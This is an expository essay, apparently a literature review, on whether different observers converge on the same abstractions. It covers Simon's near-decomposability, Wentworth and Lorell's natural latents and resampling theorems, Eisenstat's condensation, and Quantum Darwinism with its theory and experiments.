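
This argument is better than the one about the watchmakers because it explains why selection would continue to keep parts separate. But no organism is as modular as the clicking safe, and what parts gain by depending on each other can outweigh the benefit of faster improvement, as it did with mitochondria. Biologists would have to measure how often this happens.

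### What observers fail to notice

Simon also considered that people might find this structure everywhere because they cannot see anything else. Complex systems without it, he wrote, "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding", since following them would take more memory and calculation than people have. He did not settle how much of the pattern is in the world and how much comes from this limitation, but he thought evolution accounted for at least half.

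Experiments on memory strengthen the worry. Bechtel and Richardson describe work by William Chase and Simon on chess players who saw a position for a few seconds and then tried to rebuild it. Experts did far better than novices because they remembered familiar groups of pieces as units, but the difference disappeared when the position made no strategic sense. People trying to recall a text even impose an organisation on it when it has none.

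This possibility affects Convergence. If the groups are in the world, a mind with far more memory than ours should find them too, though it might also track the details inside them. If people notice only the systems that suit them, such a mind could have many useful concepts for the systems people miss, and agreement among people would be evidence mainly about people.

Scientists also tend to assume near-decomposability before they have evidence for it. Bechtel and Richardson describe how researchers begin by supposing that a system works through a few functions that hardly interact, and then look for the part that performs each one. Often they can tell only afterwards whether the assumption was realistic, from how well it predicts the system's behaviour. The assumption can easily mislead them. For example, if a radio hums when someone removes a resistor, they may wrongly conclude that the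 resistor's function is to suppress hum.

An example from the geneticist Richard Lewontin shows what scientists gain when the assumption is true. Suppose a population has ten genes with two versions each. If the genes are inherited independently, a geneticist can describe the population with ten numbers, the frequency of one version of each gene. If they are linked, the geneticist needs 1,023 numbers to record how common each combination is. The size of the summary depends on how the parts interact as well as on how many parts there are.

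Bechtel and Richardson want scientists to keep the assumption, since it may be the only way to begin and scientists discover unsuspected interactions when it fails. *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on how biochemists study chains of reactions in cells, rejects their suggestion that such chains may lack the necessary structure and argues that near-decomposability is the wrong kind of modularity to apply to them. So a system that fails Simon's test may still have parts worth studying separately.

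A system with clear groups can often be divided in more than one way. In a 2006 article, Wimsatt warns that scientists easily mistake a whole for the mere sum of its parts, and that evolved systems in particular may need several complementary divisions. Machines can need them too. The teeth of two meshed gears lock their speeds together, so the whole gearbox is one group for someone interested in rotation. But heat spreads through each gear much faster than it crosses the small area where the teeth touch, so each gear is its own group for someone interested in temperature. Both divisions come from the strengths of real interactions, but an observer has to decide which interactions to consider before Simon's method can find any groups.

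### From groups to observers

Wimsatt (1994), in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, offers a way to connect such groups to observers. He calls something robust, and counts it as real, if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. If four methods each have an independent 20 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all four are wrong is 0.16 per cent.

The independence is essential. Microscopists once took the mesosome for a structure inside bacteria because it appeared under a variety of treatments. But its size and number changed with the method of preparation, and researchers eventually learned how to produce or avoid mesosomes. They now regard the mesosome as damage caused by the preparation.

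Some boundaries are much better candidates for natural abstractions than others because they show up in more kinds of interaction. The walls of a room obstruct heat, light, sound and people, so creatures with quite different senses would probably divide the building in the same way. The boundary between two meshed gears shows up in temperature but not in rotation, because the gears turn together. Simon's mathematics treats the two cases alike, because it starts from one table of couplings and doesn't test whether another kind of interaction would give the same groups.

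Simon contributes mainly to the Conservation and Smallness parts of the core argument. A quantity can belong in a summary as long as it changes much more slowly than the details it replaces, even if it doesn't last forever. The gap between the two rates determines how long the summary will work. When there is a gap, a single number can replace a group of any size.

But nothing limits the number of groups. The 1.5 million dots on a photograph hardly affect each other, so each dot is its own group and needs its own number. Near-decomposability makes a summary small only when the groups are large.

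Simon's account also has no theory of distant observers. Wentworth's Lightcone Theorem, his result for finite distances, is about what far-apart regions of a system can still have in common. The theorem about rooms, by contrast, is about how rooms affect each other, and only the other rooms respond to a room's average temperature. A person outside the perfectly insulated building receives no heat from it, so the theorem gives them no reason to think in terms of rooms.

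## Is redundancy the right test of a natural abstraction?

The Telephone Theorem needs a separate summary for each chain of layers. For the house with two antennas, one chain gives a television episode and another gives heart rates. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth looked for one summary for every chain. Information that gets far along a chain is present in every layer, so he used Redundancy, which had been a consequence of the argument, as the definition of an abstraction.

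### What survives resampling

Suppose we have the genomes of 1,000 people. We replace one with a genome drawn at random, using the probabilities that the other 999 imply. The replacement will match the others wherever they are all the same, and will have about a 10 per cent chance of carrying a mutation that a tenth of them carry. We then do the same with other genomes, many times over. Individual peculiarities disappear, but whatever the genomes have in common survives, because each time we replace one, the remaining genomes still contain it. Wentworth calls this process resampling, and he defined redundant information as the information about the starting values that survives it.

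The coin and the slip of paper show how strict this definition is. If the slip is always right, we can keep redrawing each from the other forever without losing the result. But if the slip is wrong one time in ten, each redraw has a 10 per cent chance of reversing the value, so the correlation with the original shrinks by a fifth each time. After 20 redraws, about 1 per cent of it is left.

In a finite system where every combination of values is possible, enough resampling erases all information about the starting values. Wentworth's example is a stick that many people have measured. Suppose there are a million measurements, each with a typical error of 1 millimetre. Redrawing the length from the measurements moves it by about a thousandth of a millimetre, and redrawing the measurements from the length moves their average by about as much. These small random steps add up to about a millimetre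 after 500,000 rounds. The length is not conserved, but it lasts far longer than any single measurement error, which disappears in one round. With more measurements, it would last even longer. Wentworth's theorems assume infinitely many variables, an assumption Soares objected to, but in practice Wentworth looks for information that resampling erases slowly.

For infinite systems, he sketched a proof that variables far apart are independent given the information that survives, no matter which chain of blankets separates them. For the house, the summary would contain both the episode and the heart rates, because each can be read at many points along its beam.

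### An exact result at finite distances

Wentworth's 2023 Lightcone Theorem avoids the infinite limit. It applies to a network in which each variable depends directly only on its neighbours. At each step, we redraw a set of variables, no two of them adjacent, given the current values of their neighbours. The theorem is that after T steps, any groups of variables at least 2T links apart are independent given the starting values.

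This is because influence takes time to spread. Each redraw adds fresh randomness at one variable. On the next step this can affect the neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on, so by the last step it has spread at most T − 1 links. A single redraw can therefore affect two groups only if they are within 2(T − 1) links of each other. Groups further apart depend on separate random draws, so any dependence between them must come from the starting values. Wentworth's own proof is longer. He imagines freezing a ring of variables around one group and shows that the effects don't reach the group or the distant variables in time. A reader suggested the shorter argument given here, and Wentworth replied that it probably works.

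With ten steps of resampling, for example, the theorem guarantees that variables 20 links apart are exactly independent, while the Telephone Theorem guarantees nothing definite at that distance. But the starting values are as long a list as the system itself, so they are hardly a summary. Another reader complained that the theorem rules out only influences that could never have arrived. Wentworth agreed that this part is obvious in hindsight, but he thinks resampling is the useful part because it also erases details that could have mattered but that noise almost always wipes out. He wants a summary that keeps only the information the starting values still give about the final ones.

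With more steps, the summary keeps less detail and covers only longer distances. This finite-step theorem suits a mechanic standing near a gearbox better than one about infinity does. But it doesn't establish how quickly the summary shrinks as T grows, so Smallness still needs a separate argument. Wentworth listed two open problems: approximating the summary well and writing it down efficiently.

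### From the smallest latent to the natural latent

Wentworth's second definition starts from latents, the unobserved variables that a model uses to explain observed ones. A latent mediates between the parts of a system if the parts are independent once we know it. Mediators are easy to find. The complete history of every molecule in a room mediates between thermometers on two of its walls, but it contains far more information than anyone needs. Wentworth therefore asked for the smallest mediator, one that we could work out from any other.

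The smallest mediator has to be redundant. If we know every part of the system except one, only that part is still uncertain, and it has nothing left to be correlated with. So all the parts but one form a mediator, and we can work out the smallest mediator from them. Since this is true whichever part we leave out, resampling one part at a time cannot destroy the smallest mediator.

The third definition, the natural latent, requires both properties from the start. The latent must mediate between the parts and be redundantly recoverable from them. In the strong version, any single part is enough to recover the latent. In the weak version, the latent can still be recovered when any one part is left out. Wentworth and Lorell use the strong version in their 2025 paper and give temperature as the standard example. Two separate chunks of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, and their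 molecules are otherwise independent.

A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, and their average energy gives the temperature to within about two millionths of a degree. Observers who measure different cubic millimetres will therefore agree almost perfectly. A single molecule's energy typically differs from the average by about 80 per cent, so if the parts are single molecules, temperature passes only the weak version of the test. Mediation also depends on what the observer can calculate. If the gas was once warm on one side and cold on the other, someone who could trace every collision backwards would find further connections between the chunks.

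*Approximately deterministic natural latents* uses 2,000 rolls of a loaded die, divided into two sets of 1,000. Once we know the loading, the two sets are independent, just as single rolls are, and we can estimate the loading fairly well from either set. For a die close to fair, 1,000 rolls give the chance of a six to within about 1.2 percentage points. The loading is therefore the smallest summary of everything in the first set that helps predict the second. It is also the most information that we can calculate from either set separately. Any other variable with these properties must give approximately the same information about the rolls.

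The total number of sixes in all 2,000 rolls cannot replace the loading, although it looks like a good substitute. Given the exact total, the number of sixes in the first set determines the number in the second, so the two sets are not independent. The loading works partly because nobody can recover it exactly.

Many systems have no natural latent. Two parts X₁ and X₂ have an exact one only if we can calculate the same quantity from either part alone, and the parts are independent given that quantity. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the interesting cases are usually approximate.

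### When one agent's concept fixes another's

The main theorem of the 2025 paper is about two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to the same observations but model them with different latents. Both divide the observations into the same parts, X₁ and X₂, and each agent's latent mediates between those parts. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out hers. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure of this, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

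Suppose Alice's latent is natural, so that we can calculate it from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything calculated from X₁ is independent of anything calculated from X₂. Since we can calculate Alice's latent either way, it must be independent of itself given Bob's latent. Only a constant is independent of itself, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

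Suppose Alice has the guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so hers must be a function of X₂ as well. This is the strong version of redundancy. The argument gives Wentworth a much better reason to require redundancy than the intuition that good concepts turn up in many places, because no weaker condition would guarantee a translation.

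The result also holds approximately. If Λ_A is Alice's latent and Λ_B is Bob's, a standard inequality says that

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ_B) + H(Λ_A | X₁) + H(Λ_A | X₂).

The uncertainty about Alice's latent is at most the sum of the errors in the conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a biased coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch predicts the more common side in the first almost perfectly, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. Anyone who knows the bias must therefore be able to predict that side with at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty, and the actual figure is about 0.041 bits.

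The theorem gives Convergence only limited support. It guarantees that Bob's latent contains the information in Alice's, but his may contain much more. If Bob tracks every molecule, temperature is a function of what he tracks, even if he has never thought of calculating it. The theorem also assumes that the agents already make the same predictions. Chaos can bring different observers' predictions together, but two learners with different data or very different amounts of computing power may still disagree. Wentworth and Lorell weaken the assumption slightly by requiring Alice and Bob to agree only about the observations in question.

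### Two noisy copies of a bit

Information theorists studied a similar problem in the 1970s. Péter Gács and János Körner measured what two variables have in common by the size of the largest variable that we can calculate from either one alone. Aaron Wyner asked how much information about the two variables a third must contain for them to be independent once we know the third. Gács and Körner's measure corresponds to redundancy and Wyner's to mediation.

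Suppose we copy a fair bit twice, and each copy is wrong 1 per cent of the time. The three measures of what the copies share give quite different values.

| Measure | Bits shared by the copies |
|---|---|
| Gács and Körner's common information | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0.86 |
| Wyner's common information | 0.98 |

The first figure is zero because the copies sometimes disagree. All four combinations of values are possible, so only a constant can be calculated from either copy with the same result every time. The figure would still be zero if the copies were wrong only one time in a billion, so an exact test would find almost no natural abstractions in a noisy world. Mutual information always lies between the other two measures, and all three are equal if and only if an exact natural latent exists.

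The approximate test gives a more sensible answer. Given the original bit, the two copies are exactly independent, and each copy leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the original, so the bit is a good approximate natural latent. If the copies are wrong 10 per cent of the time, each leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the original, more than the 0.32 bits the copies share. The original bit then fails the strong version of the test. With 1,000 such copies, it would easily pass the weak version, because the majority vote of any 999 copies is almost never wrong.

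### Random latents and deterministic ones

Wentworth and Lorell have used two approximate forms of redundancy. A deterministic natural latent must be nearly certain given either part of the system. The condition for a stochastic natural latent is looser, requiring only that once we know one part, the other adds almost nothing about the latent. For example, a latent could combine the temperature of a gas with the result of an unrelated coin flip. We can't learn the flip from either chunk of gas, so this latent fails the deterministic test by one bit. It passes the stochastic test because the second chunk adds no information about the flip.

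Random latents are easier to look for in data, but deterministic ones give better guarantees of translation. The two researchers therefore wanted to show that a good deterministic natural latent exists wherever a good random one does. This is easy to show for exact natural latents. In August 2025 they announced a proof for approximate ones in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists"). According to the announcement, the deterministic latent's error would be at most about nine times the random one's.

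The proof relied on an earlier result, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which was supposed to show that a latent stays nearly as redundant if we redraw it using only one of the two parts. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that this step was invalid, and nobody could repair it. The failure also affected the 2025 paper. In a note on the paper's background, Wentworth and Lorell explain that they wrote only about deterministic latents because they thought the proof showed that this lost no generality. The translation theorem does not need the failed step.

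Gillen and Harwood kept working on the conjecture. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood showed that any latent we can calculate from the two parts X and Y has redundancy errors of at most H(Y | X) and H(X | Y), so if the parts are nearly copies of each other, almost any function of them is redundant. The bound doesn't help when each part has many details of its own, as two chunks of gas do.

A new proof followed on 11 August 2026, in Lorell's *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. Lorell had spent about a month getting language models to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It shows that for any X and Y with finitely many values, and any latent Λ, there is a function Γ of X and Y such that

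I(X; Y | Γ) + H(Γ | X) + H(Γ | Y) ≤ C × [I(X; Y | Λ) + I(Λ; X | Y) + I(Λ; Y | X)],

where C is the same number in every case. The left side adds up the errors of Γ as a deterministic natural latent, and the right side adds up those of Λ as a random one. Lorell's proof gives C = 1,771. A researcher who had written the conjecture in Lean independently confirmed that the proof also covers that version. In the discussion below Lorell's post, other people reported Lean proofs that reduce C to 698 and then to 96, and one that it cannot be less than 1.948. Another Lean proof covers any number of parts, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

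So the conjecture is true, but the guarantee is still weak. For the copies with 1 per cent errors, the original bit has a total random error of 0.12 bits, so with C = 96 the theorem guarantees only a deterministic latent with an error below about 11 bits. A constant Γ, which summarises nothing, has a total error of just 0.86 bits, because its error always equals the information that X and Y share. Using one of the copies as the latent gives an error of 0.14 bits. Lorell expects the true value of C to be between 2 and 5, which would make the theorem useful for cases like this.

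The theorem cannot be strengthened to guarantee that Γ mediates at least as well as Λ, with redundancy errors at most some fixed multiple of Λ's. A counterexample by the AI model Claude Opus 5 uses two noisy copies of a bit. Let Λ reveal the first copy 1 per cent of the time and otherwise be blank. Λ then mediates slightly better than a constant does, and its redundancy error is only 0.0014 bits. A deterministic function cannot reveal the copy just 1 per cent of the time, and any such function that mediates as well as Λ has a redundancy error of at least 0.14 bits, 100 times as much. If Λ reveals the copy even more rarely, the ratio can be as large as we like.

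### Which parts count?

Every version of the test starts with a list of parts, and much of the criticism is about where the list comes from.

Information can pass the redundancy test even when only two variables share it. Suppose a locked drawer holds a letter and its photocopy. If we redraw one variable at a time, the redrawn document always matches the other, so the full text survives forever, although nothing outside the drawer depends on it. Two neighbouring atoms that are tightly linked to each other and independent of everything else would pass for the same reason. Wentworth's remedy is to redraw several variables at once, which destroys anything held in only two places, but someone then has to decide how many copies are enough.

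The example of a dog shows how hard it is to choose that number. Wentworth accepts that nobody can recognise a dog from one atom, so the strong version is too strict if the parts are atoms. The weak version is too lenient, since a dog is still recognisable after losing far more than one atom. He would prefer a condition about random samples, for example that most samples of 2 per cent of the atoms are enough to recognise the dog. The obvious way to formalise this fails, because a code can spread a message so that any 2 per cent of the variables reveal it but no single variable reveals anything. But Wentworth notes that each variable in such a code has to hold an enormous amount of information, so limiting the size of the variables might make the condition work.

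For dogs in general, Wentworth and Lorell take the parts to be large random groups of dogs. Each group gives a good estimate of what dogs are usually like, even though some dogs have three legs. This appears circular, because somebody has to know which animals are dogs before forming the groups. Wentworth compares it to an algorithm that sorts data into clusters. One equation gives each animal's cluster based on the clusters' typical features, and another gives those features based on the animals in each cluster. Together, the equations usually have only a few solutions. Somebody still has to choose which features to compare, and Wentworth hopes that most reasonable choices give the same clusters.

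A different difficulty is that "tree" is not a natural latent over individual trees. Two firs have more in common with each other than either has with an oak, so knowing what all trees share does not make the firs independent. "Tree" might instead be a natural latent over species, and "fir" one over individual firs. Concepts would then form levels, but the definition of a natural latent describes only one level at a time.

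Numbers fit the redundancy test worst. A reader of *Natural Abstractions* asked about the three things on the floor of their room: a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water. None of these objects contains any information about "three". If we took sets of three things as the parts, every set would show the number, but we would have chosen the sets by counting. Since people can count any objects, however unrelated, the usefulness of "three" probably has little to do with information stored in several places. Redundancy may be a good test for properties like temperature and still miss some concepts that different minds share.

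### Two particles, two descriptions

Chan, Lang and Jenner object that the definitions depend on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles sit on a track, joined by a short spring. The position of their centre varies by about a metre and their separation by about 2 millimetres, both following bell curves and independent of each other. Either particle's position gives the location of the pair to within about a millimetre, and the two positions share about 9 bits. But a physicist could describe the same system by its centre and its separation, which share no information, so the redundant information is absent from that description.

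A change of variables can also create redundancy. Suppose the two particles are unconnected, and one varies in position by about a metre while the other varies by about a millimetre. Their positions share no information, but their centre and separation share about 9 bits, because both depend almost entirely on the first particle.

Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe strongly favours variables that each describe what is in one small patch of space and time. He argued that it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of distant patches, and that an evolving organism's senses would not normally mix them either. Observers may still describe the contents of each patch in different ways, but relabelling those contents doesn't change how much information the patch shares with other patches.

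Erik Jenner answered that he was "tentatively skeptical". He thought it very reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, even though the centre of mass depends on all of them. He also doubted that allowing only local changes of variables would solve the problem. A series of changes to small, overlapping neighbourhoods can combine into one that mixes variables across the whole system. Even a change that involves fewer variables than we redraw at once can sometimes affect which information is redundant.

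Wentworth has a good answer to the example itself. If we start from the positions of the joined particles, the centre is an approximate natural latent, since we can estimate it closely from either position. An observer can then derive the physicist's description from local variables, so it need not be a rival starting point. But this works only if physics has already supplied the list of places, so the definition of redundancy depends on Locality. Locality also doesn't fix the size of the patches, and whether temperature passes the strong version depends on whether a part is a cubic millimetre or a molecule. Wentworth expects this remaining freedom to make little difference.

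### Condensation

A natural latent also combines everything the parts share, without specifying how to divide it into separate quantities. The patches of a gear share both its rotation speed ω and its temperature T. Neither number alone makes the patches independent, so a natural latent must hold the same information as the pair. The translation theorem implies that Bob's latent determines the pair, but not that he divides it into speed and temperature as Alice does. Wentworth regards the division as a separate problem.

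Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with this problem more directly. *Condensation* (Harwood, 2026) introduces the theory through data compression, where the entropy of a variable is roughly the number of bits needed to store it. Condensation stores a set of observed variables as latents, and labels each latent with the observed variables it helps describe. To recover any selection of observed variables, we read every latent whose label includes at least one of them. The scheme is perfect if, for every selection, this takes no more bits than the selection's entropy.

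Suppose we observe two patches of a gear and one patch of the wall of its box, all at the same temperature. These three patches have no natural latent. Temperature alone leaves the gear patches correlated, but if we add the gear's speed, the latent can no longer be recovered from the wall patch. A condensation can store the temperature with a label for all three patches, the speed with a label for the two gear patches, and the remaining details of each patch separately. If speed and temperature are independent, storing their product in place of the speed would waste bits, because the product repeats some of the information already stored in the temperature. The condensation keeps speed and temperature separate because different sets of patches share them. If we observed only the gear, both would have the same label, and this argument for separating them would no longer apply.

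Noise prevents perfect condensation, just as it prevents exact natural latents. For the two copies with 1 per cent errors, we can store the original bit and a separate record of each copy's errors. Recovering both copies then takes 1.16 bits and recovering one takes 1.08, compared with minimums of 1.14 and 1. The excess is small, so the original bit is still a good shared latent. But condensation, like natural latents, depends on which variables we start with. The particles on a spring have a large shared latent if we describe them by their positions, and none if we describe them by their centre and separation.

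## Do redundant physical records make observers agree?

Two people looking at the same chair receive different photons, yet they agree about where the chair is. Quantum Darwinism, a research programme that the physicist Wojciech Zurek began around 2000, tries to explain such agreement from quantum mechanics alone. It is the closest thing in physics to the step from Redundancy to Convergence. The name refers to the way some facts about an object are copied many times into its surroundings while others are not copied at all.

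### From decoherence to copies

A quantum object can be in a superposition of two places. Physicists can tell this apart from being in one place or the other because a superposition produces interference, such as the striped pattern that particles form after passing through two slits.

Suppose a dust grain is in such a superposition and a photon bounces off it. The photon leaves slightly differently depending on where the grain is, so the two become entangled. Someone who examines only the grain now finds weaker interference, because part of the evidence for the superposition lies in the relation between grain and photon. After enough photons, no practical test on the grain can distinguish it from a grain in a single place. Physicists call this process decoherence, and they call the states it leaves undisturbed pointer states. The grain's pointer states are definite positions.

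Decoherence alone does not explain why observers agree. In *Redundant Information from Thermal Illumination*, Riedel and Zurek (2011) point out that if several people measured a decohered object directly, each in a different way, they would disturb it and get incompatible results. But people rarely measure objects directly. Looking at a chair does not disturb it, because your eyes only catch photons that have already bounced off it. Zurek therefore treats a property as objective when many separate fragments of the environment each carry nearly all the information about it. *Quantum Darwinism* (2009) defines redundancy as the number of such fragments.

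### Looking for a plateau

The standard test plots the mutual information between the object and a fragment of its environment against the fragment's size. If a small fragment contains nearly all the information about the object and the rest of the environment only repeats it, the curve rises steeply and then stays flat.

Riedel and Zurek (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, calculated this curve for a small sphere in a superposition of two places, with light falling on it from one direction. Let τ be the decoherence time, which sets how fast interference fades. After a time t much longer than τ, an observer who catches a fraction f of the light, up to about half, has roughly

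1 − 0.72 × e^(−ft/τ)

bits of information about where the sphere is. Their full formula gives these values after 100 decoherence times:

| Share of the light | Information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.72 |
| 5% | 0.995 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 95% | 1.005 |
| 99% | 1.28 |
| 100% | 2.00 |

The first bit is which of the two places the sphere is in. The second bit is about the superposition, and an observer would need almost all of the light to learn it. (In quantum mechanics, two systems can share up to twice as much information as the smaller one could hold classically.) About 4.3 per cent of the light is enough to get 99 per cent of the first bit, so 23 observers could each locate the sphere without sharing any photons.

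The number of copies grows in proportion to time. Riedel and Zurek estimate that after one microsecond in sunlight, a dust grain one micrometre across has left about 100 million copies of its location in the scattered light. Their main derivation assumes an object much smaller than the wavelength, but the grain is larger than the wavelength at which sunlight is brightest, about half a micrometre, so the figure is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The copies last because the photons carry them away.

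The number of copies depends on which directions the light comes from. Inside an oven that glows equally from all sides, decoherence is as fast as it can be, but the light makes no copies. The photons' directions are already completely random, so scattering cannot add information to them, and an observer who relied on the scattered light would see nothing. With lamps or the sun, most directions start out empty, and Riedel and Zurek expect only a modest loss of copies.

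### Why entanglement does not spread

Entanglement cannot be copied 100 million times, as the classical answer can. If two particles are as strongly entangled as possible, the pair is in a completely definite state. Measuring a third particle can't reduce uncertainty about the pair, because there is none, so neither of the two can be correlated with the third. This is the extreme case of the monogamy that limits Bell correlations.

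For the same reason, nobody can build a machine that copies arbitrary quantum states. Qi and Ranard (2020), in *Emergent classicality in general multipartite states and channels*, explain that such a machine could copy one half of an entangled pair, leaving the other half fully entangled with both copies.

*Generic emergence of classical features in quantum Darwinism* (Brandão, Piani and Horodecki, 2013) turned this into a general theorem. Suppose a system A starts out uncorrelated with n other systems, and all of them then interact in any way. For most of the other systems, the result is nearly the same as if someone had measured A in one particular way and sent each system a message that depended on the outcome. The measurement is the same for all of them, though the messages may differ. An observer with one small fragment therefore cannot learn about a property of A that is incompatible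 with the one other observers can learn about.

The theorem needs A to have a limited number of distinguishable states, d. It allows for a fraction δ of exceptional fragments, and for the rest the error is at most

(27 ln 2 × d⁶ × log d / (nδ³))^(1/3).

If A is a qubit, a quantum system with two distinguishable states, and there are 10¹⁵ fragments, the error is about 0.01 for all but 1 per cent of them, though that 1 per cent is still ten trillion fragments. An error of 2 would mean the two processes were perfectly distinguishable.

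Qi and Ranard proved that the number of exceptions does not have to grow with the environment. They call the exceptional region a quantum Markov blanket, and its size is at most

2d⁶ × ln d / ε²

fragments, where ε is the error for every single fragment outside it. For a qubit and an error of 0.01, that is about 890,000 fragments, however large the environment.

Their proof resembles the newer version of the Telephone Theorem, but it adds fragments one at a time instead of removing variables. At each step, we choose the fragment whose best measurement adds the most information about A. The total cannot exceed the entropy of A, so if A has one bit of entropy, at least one of the first 1,000 fragments adds at most a thousandth of a bit. The fragments chosen before that one form the blanket. Given the results of measuring them, no other single fragment reveals more than a thousandth of a bit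 about A.

The bounds are much weaker for larger systems. For ten qubits, d is 1,024, and the formula allows a blanket of 1.6 × 10²³ fragments. Brandão and colleagues note that some dependence on the size of A is unavoidable, since each part of a large system could end up intact in a different place.

### A shared question may have no answer

The theorems guarantee that observers cannot learn incompatible things, but not that they learn anything. Brandão and colleagues use "objectivity of observables" to mean that all the observers have access to the same question, and "objectivity of outcomes" to mean that they can find the answer and agree on it. Objectivity of observables holds for any interaction, but objectivity of outcomes fails for a typical random one, because any fragment smaller than half the environment then contains almost no information about the answer.

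If the information does reach many observers, they will mostly agree. Two people who each identify the right answer 99 per cent of the time must agree at least 98 per cent of the time. Brandão and colleagues prove a general result of this kind and conclude that agreement about outcomes depends on the particular interactions found in nature.

This makes the contribution to Convergence narrower than it first appears. Quantum mechanics explains why one observer cannot see definite positions while another sees superpositions of them, but not why there is anything to see. The problem it solves does not arise in classical physics.

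### Tests in the laboratory

Early tests used very small environments. In 2019 a team in China used six photons to imitate an object and the light scattered from it. *Revealing the emergence of classicality in nitrogen-vacancy centers* (2018) describes an experiment in diamond. The system was a defect made of a nitrogen atom next to a missing carbon atom, and the environment was a handful of nearby carbon-13 nuclei, whose spins respond to the defect's state. The team used controlled pulses to manipulate and measure several of these nuclei, and reported the first laboratory verification of the process.

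Zhu, Salice and colleagues (2025), in *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits*, went further with a 12-qubit circuit. Two qubits formed the system, in a superposition of 00 and 11. The other ten formed the environment, standing in for photons. Each interacted with the system through a gate with random settings, so it recorded the system's state imperfectly. The team reconstructed the state of the system for each pattern of readings from the environment. These states were widely scattered with two environment qubits but clustered near 00 and 11 with ten. An observer who read only some of the ten could tell whether the system was in 00 or 11 by checking whether zeros outnumbered ones.

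They measured the plateau itself in a nine-qubit circuit, with one qubit as the system and four as its environment. At the best setting, one environment qubit carried about one bit of information about the system. A second or third added no more, but all four together carried 1.83 bits, close to the theoretical maximum of two.

The remaining four qubits were meant to disturb the environment, but at the best setting their gates had no effect, so the plateau was clearest without disturbance. It also appeared at nearby settings, so redundancy can tolerate a little scrambling. Since the team designed the gates to make copies, the experiment is good evidence that the theory describes such interactions correctly, but it can't show how common they are outside a laboratory.

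### Scrambled, hidden and mistaken records

Interactions that make perfect copies may be rare. Strasberg (2026), in *Redundant Records of the Past*, argues that the usual models need carefully chosen forces and an environment whose parts start out uncorrelated. These models also never reach thermal equilibrium, unlike most large systems. Photons suit the theory unusually well because they hardly interact with each other. Air molecules that bounce off an object soon collide with other molecules, which scrambles the record until no accessible part of the air reveals it. *The Rise and Fall of Redundancy in Decoherence and Quantum Darwinism* (2012) describes how interactions within the environment eventually destroy the copies that decoherence made.

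Even scattered light may not explain what people see. In the calculation for a small sphere, the information is in tiny shifts in the phase of the light, which human eyes cannot detect. Strasberg points out that an object big enough to see reflects light in a much more obvious way, through its outline, brightness and colour, and would do so even if it had never been in a superposition. The 100 million copies therefore show that the light contains the information, but not that any creature can use it.

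Strasberg also objects that the standard definition of redundancy compares the environment with the object's present state, whereas records are always about the past, as a fossil is evidence that dinosaurs once existed. Fossilization also doesn't make many copies of the record. Estimates for *Tyrannosaurus rex* range from one recovered fossil per 16,000 individuals to one per 80 million. But many people can study a single bone because it is large and durable. Similarly, a photon detector destroys the photon it detects, but turns the event into an electrical signal that everyone in the room can read. Strasberg proposes a broader definition that compares present records with past events, and shows in several models that redundancy in this sense can last after the standard kind has disappeared.

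Agreement can also be a poor guide to accuracy. In one of Strasberg's examples, each qubit in the environment matches a past event with a probability close to 1, and all the qubits match each other perfectly. If each is wrong 1 per cent of the time, 100 observers who each read a different qubit will always agree, and 1 per cent of the time they will all be wrong. Strasberg does not count these as 100 redundant records, because reading a second qubit adds no information to the first. The observers' agreement still satisfies Convergence, even when they are all wrong.

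### What counts as a separate fragment?

All of this assumes a given division of the world into a system and fragments. Brandão and colleagues partly remove the assumption, since any of the interacting systems can be A. But Qi and Ranard acknowledge that a different division might lead to a different common measurement. Natural latents have the same problem with the choice of variables.

Jess Riedel, the physicist who commented on the 2023 review, has tried to solve it with spatial locality. In *Classical Branch Structure from Spatial Redundancy in a Many-Body Wavefunction* (2016), he starts from a quantum state of many small sites in space, with no preferred object, observer or environment. He looks for facts recorded in several separate regions and asks whether they divide the state into branches, which are components where all these facts are definite.

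Redundant records alone don't guarantee that observers agree. A code that protects quantum computers from errors provides a counterexample. In a square grid of 10,000 qubits, reading any complete row reveals one fact, and reading any complete column reveals another. Each fact has 100 separate records, but the two facts are incompatible, so no branch can make both definite. The code can store both sets of records because each record stretches across the grid, so every row crosses every column.

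Riedel rules out such cases by fixing a length and counting a fact only if it has at least three records, each small enough to fit in a sphere of that radius and at least that far from the others. All such facts are compatible and together define a single set of branches. Two records would be too few, because the two particles of an entangled pair can each hold a record of two incompatible facts. He suggests, not entirely seriously, a length of 20 centimetres, to include everything that several human brains could record.

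Wentworth gave much the same answer to Chan, Lang and Jenner. Neither answer is complete, because locality doesn't determine the size of the patches. *Emergence of outcomes in quantum mechanics* (2019) also says it is unclear whether the definition needs a length scale. In *Wavefunction branches demand a definition!*, Riedel (2025) adds that the branches in his earlier proposal probably don't form a tree over time, in which each branch grows out of a single earlier one.

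He now sees more promise in definitions based on how many simple local operations a task requires. Jordan Taylor and Ian McCulloch propose that two components are branches if they are fairly easy to tell apart but extremely hard to bring back into interference. Under this definition, one quantum state can have several incompatible sets of branches. A rival definition by Don Weingarten gives a unique set, but someone must first choose the value of a free parameter.

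### From a position to a tree

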